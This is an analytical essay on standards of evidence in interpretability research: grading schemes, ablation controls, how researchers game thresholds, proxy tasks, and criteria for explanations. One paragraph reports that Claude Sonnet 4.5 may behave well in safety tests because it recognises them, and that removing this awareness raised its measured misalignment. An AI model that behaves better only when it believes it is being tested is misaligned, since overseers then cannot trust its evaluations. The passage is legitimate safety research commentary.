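Medical trials are slow and expensive, so a doctor often has only a few to go on. Ablations are quick and inexpensive, so researchers can easily fix imprecision, but they can also try many versions and report the best. Three kinds of ablation, two measures of success and two ways of choosing token positions make 12 versions. Suppose the claim is false and each version has a 10 percent chance of passing anyway. If the versions were independent, at least one would pass with probability $1-0.9^{12}$, or about 72 percent. Real versions overlap, so the probability would be lower, but it could still be far above 10 percent.

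The analogy between medicine and interpretability works best for indirectness, GRADE's term for a mismatch between the evidence and the claim. An experiment on one set of prompts may not apply to another, just as a trial on young men may not apply to elderly women. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. GRADE's check for indirectness is therefore more useful to interpretability than the high starting grade it gives to randomised trials.

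### When a correlation is better evidence than an ablation

Ranking interventions above correlations assumes that the main doubt is whether the model uses the component, but sometimes the main doubt is what the component detects. Suppose researchers claim that a model refuses dangerous requests partly because a feature detects danger. The feature may instead cause refusals by detecting rude wording, or it may detect danger without the model using the feature.

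The researchers can run three tests. They can check whether the feature predicts danger on a set of prompts that includes polite dangerous requests and rude harmless ones. They can ablate the feature and see whether refusals fall. Or they can ablate it and check whether refusals fall by more than they do for random features of similar size. These are invented probabilities of a positive result under each explanation:

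| Test | The claim is true | It detects rude wording | It detects danger but is unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled correlation | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Uncontrolled ablation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Controlled ablation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The uncontrolled ablation has a fair chance of success even if the model doesn't use the feature, because a large edit can damage the model in other ways. To find how strongly a positive result supports the claim, a reader has to weight the rivals by how plausible they are. If $w_j$ is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to rival $R_j$, the likelihood ratio is

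$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{\sum_j w_j\,P(E \mid R_j)}$$

If rude wording is the likelier rival, with 90 percent of that share, the controlled correlation has a ratio of $0.90/(0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.90)$, or 6.7. With the shares reversed, the results are very different:

| Test | Ratio if rude wording is the likelier rival | Ratio if an unused feature is the likelier rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled correlation | 6.7 | 1.1 |
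| Uncontrolled ablation | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Controlled ablation | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Controlled correlation and controlled ablation | 25.7 | 18.6 |

A reader who is initially 20 percent confident in the claim, and mainly suspects that the feature detects rude wording instead, should be about 63 percent confident after the controlled correlation but only 28 percent confident after the uncontrolled ablation. Even the controlled ablation hardly helps this reader, because a comparison with random features doesn't reveal what this feature detects. A reader who mainly suspects that the feature is unused should learn almost nothing from the correlation.

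Joshi and colleagues' ladder ranks both ablations above the correlation, regardless of which rival explanation is more likely. Mechanistic Validity does somewhat better because its second tier requires a random control, so the uncontrolled ablation and the correlation both leave the claim at Proposed. However, it gives no credit for the correlation's controls when they remove the main doubt.

The last row supports the requirement in Mechanistic Validity for several kinds of evidence, assuming that the two tests are independent under each explanation. Together the tests give strong support whichever rival explanation is more likely, because each rules out the rival that the other can't. A ranking of methods wouldn't capture this, so a useful grade has to depend on which explanations the tests have eliminated.

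### Rigor and box-ticking

The best argument for grades is that their lists of requirements show which tests nobody has done. For the indirect-object circuit, the missing test was specificity. A reader could read every paper on that circuit without noticing the gap, because each paper reports only its own tests.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that papers often report carefully selected examples, leave out failures and lack simple baselines. A grade that depends on baselines and failure cases gives authors a reason to report them. Grades can also make modest results respectable. Mechanistic Validity states that a verdict of "Causally suggestive" or "Mechanistically supported" is publishable without inflation, and predicts that most studies of one circuit in one model will receive one of the two. Joshi and colleagues' ladder gives authors accurate verbs for such results.

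The first argument against grades is that researchers will look for the easiest test that qualifies. Joshi and colleagues' ladder gives no credit for a more careful experiment on the same rung, and authors can close a gap between claim and evidence just by rewording the claim, as in the indirect-object example.

Mechanistic Validity makes this harder by requiring several types of evidence, but authors can still exploit its thresholds. The third tier requires the same result across any two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds, so authors can pick the two that are easiest to pass. They can also choose the size of the circuit after seeing the results. Suppose that, on the same model, two methods share 4 of their top 10 heads, for a Jaccard similarity of 4/16, or 0.25. If they share 14 of their top 20, the similarity is 14/26, or 0.54, which passes the threshold of 0.5.

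A claim also earns no credit for exceeding a threshold. A team whose circuit recovers 71 percent of the behaviour could spend a month finding out what the other 29 percent depends on or meeting the next requirement. Only the second could raise the claim's tier, though the field might learn more from the first.

Even a sensible score can discourage careful work once someone attaches a threshold to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and all the control behaviours:

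$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(S,B')|}$$

Suppose ablating a circuit has an effect of 0.6 on the target behaviour and 0.2 on a single control, so specificity is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If the researchers test four more controls and find an effect of 0.2 on each, the score falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 1.0), or 0.375. The circuit is no less specific, but its score is worse because the researchers ran more controls. Averaging the control effects instead of summing them would avoid this.

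*Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration against real results. It also says that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. If journals or funders required high grades, researchers would have a reason to work on toy models, where they could run every test, even when the important questions are about large models.

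Grading could hurt exploratory work most. Potts wants the field to go on in its "creative, chaotic way", with wild experiments alongside careful theory. Grades needn't prevent this, since Mechanistic Validity accepts untested claims as legitimate. But a reviewer comparing 20 papers may well treat a grade of "Proposed" as a low mark, regardless of the scheme's instructions.

How much of this happens would depend on what readers see. A verdict that lists the missing tests is hard to mistake for general approval, and it helps the next researcher choose an experiment. A bare label encourages authors to aim for the label. Reporting checklists give some reason for concern, because the clearest improvement at machine-learning conferences was in hardware descriptions, which take one sentence to write. Joshi and colleagues offer their checklist as a tool for authors and "not as a scorecard for evaluating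 past work", but nothing in it prevents that use.

### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by what it helps people do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger goal such as making AI safe. It prefers to start with simple methods such as prompting, probing and steering, and advises researchers to design new ones only after these have failed.

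One result the team used to support this approach concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model. A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post on the forum LessWrong, subtracting a direction for this awareness from Sonnet 4.5's activations raised its misalignment score from 0 to 8 percent. Under Mechanistic Validity, a claim about that direction would stay at Proposed if steering were the only evidence, but a developer who had relied on the score of zero would want to know about the result immediately.

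This illustrates why a low grade shouldn't stop people from acting. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still couldn't point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety, and that safety gains had come mostly from testing behaviour and adjusting training. A result that exposes a misleading safety test is at least close to such a success story.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The Claude result illustrates their point. If the edit made the model less aware of the test, 8 percent is a better estimate of how it behaves elsewhere. If the edit made the model behave worse for some unrelated reason, the figure reflects only a side effect of the edit. Comparing the edit with random directions of the same size would help separate these explanations, and a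 grading scheme would call for the same control.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but argues that the team never explains how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal. This problem is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Proxy tasks are therefore open to the same kind of gaming as grades. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that usefulness is a poor guide to basic research, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

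Joshi and colleagues are right that a proxy score alone doesn't justify trust under new conditions. Their alternative needs assumptions that may also fail under new conditions, as they acknowledge, but researchers at least know which assumption to check. A pragmatist can get part of that benefit by testing a tool on several unrelated datasets, even without knowing how the tool works.

The two views are closer than they seem, because Joshi and colleagues accept that different uses need different amounts of knowledge. A monitor that sorts requests into safe and dangerous doesn't need to know the model's individual features. If the features $h$ have been mixed together by an invertible matrix $A$, a linear classifier with weights $w$ can compensate exactly:

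$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top(Ah) = w^\top h$$

Steering a model requires more than monitoring it, because the researcher has to find the group of directions that belongs to the concept and leave the others alone. Changing a single stored fact requires finding the individual directions. A hospital choosing a monitor could therefore accept a claim too weak to support an edit to the model's knowledge, provided the monitor had also worked on data like the hospital's own.

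### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a different question, how to choose between two competing explanations. Its example is the conflicting accounts of how small networks perform group composition. Grades might not help in such a case, because both accounts could have the same grade.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace a chain of causes and make predictions that could fail. They then compare explanations by their virtues, the properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from several traditions in the philosophy of science and consider three the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (how well the explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed) and being hard to vary.

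An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity:

$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

Here $x$ is the data and $k(E)$ is the complexity of explanation $E$. Suppose the explanation "this feature detects nouns" takes 20 bits to state and gives the data a log probability of −200 bits, for a score of −220. Adding "except days of the week" makes the explanation 10 bits longer. If the exception improves the fit by only 4 bits, the score falls to −226 and the exception isn't worth adding. If it improves the fit by 30 bits, the score rises to −200, so the original explanation was too easy to improve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are often easy to vary, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary to fit the activations better.

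The virtues sometimes conflict with the tiers. Mechanistic Validity's specificity test requires a component to matter more for its own task than for related ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value unification, in which the same parts explain many behaviours, and they cite evidence that models reuse induction heads for many tasks. A head that serves three related tasks equally well would score well on unification but could fail the specificity test. Specificity matters if researchers claim the head exists to do one task, but not if they claim it does one operation that several tasks need.

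Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on practical tasks as one kind of fruitfulness, so usefulness supports an explanation but isn't the only thing that matters. This seems fairer than making usefulness the whole test or leaving it out.

The framework is harder to apply than it looks from its formulas. Few interpretability claims include a probability for the data. For example, "this head copies names" doesn't include one unless someone adds how often the head should fail. An explanation's complexity also depends on the language the researcher states it in, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the proposal largely conceptual.

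There is also no rule for weighing one virtue against another. The 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit is simpler than the 26-head version and slightly more faithful, but it leaves out the backup heads, so it can't predict what happens when someone removes the name movers. One reader could reasonably prefer the simpler circuit and another the one that predicts more. Epidemiologists have the same freedom when they apply Bradford Hill's considerations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's table applies the virtues to whole methods, such as SAEs and circuit analysis, so it doesn't show whether two people would agree about a single claim.
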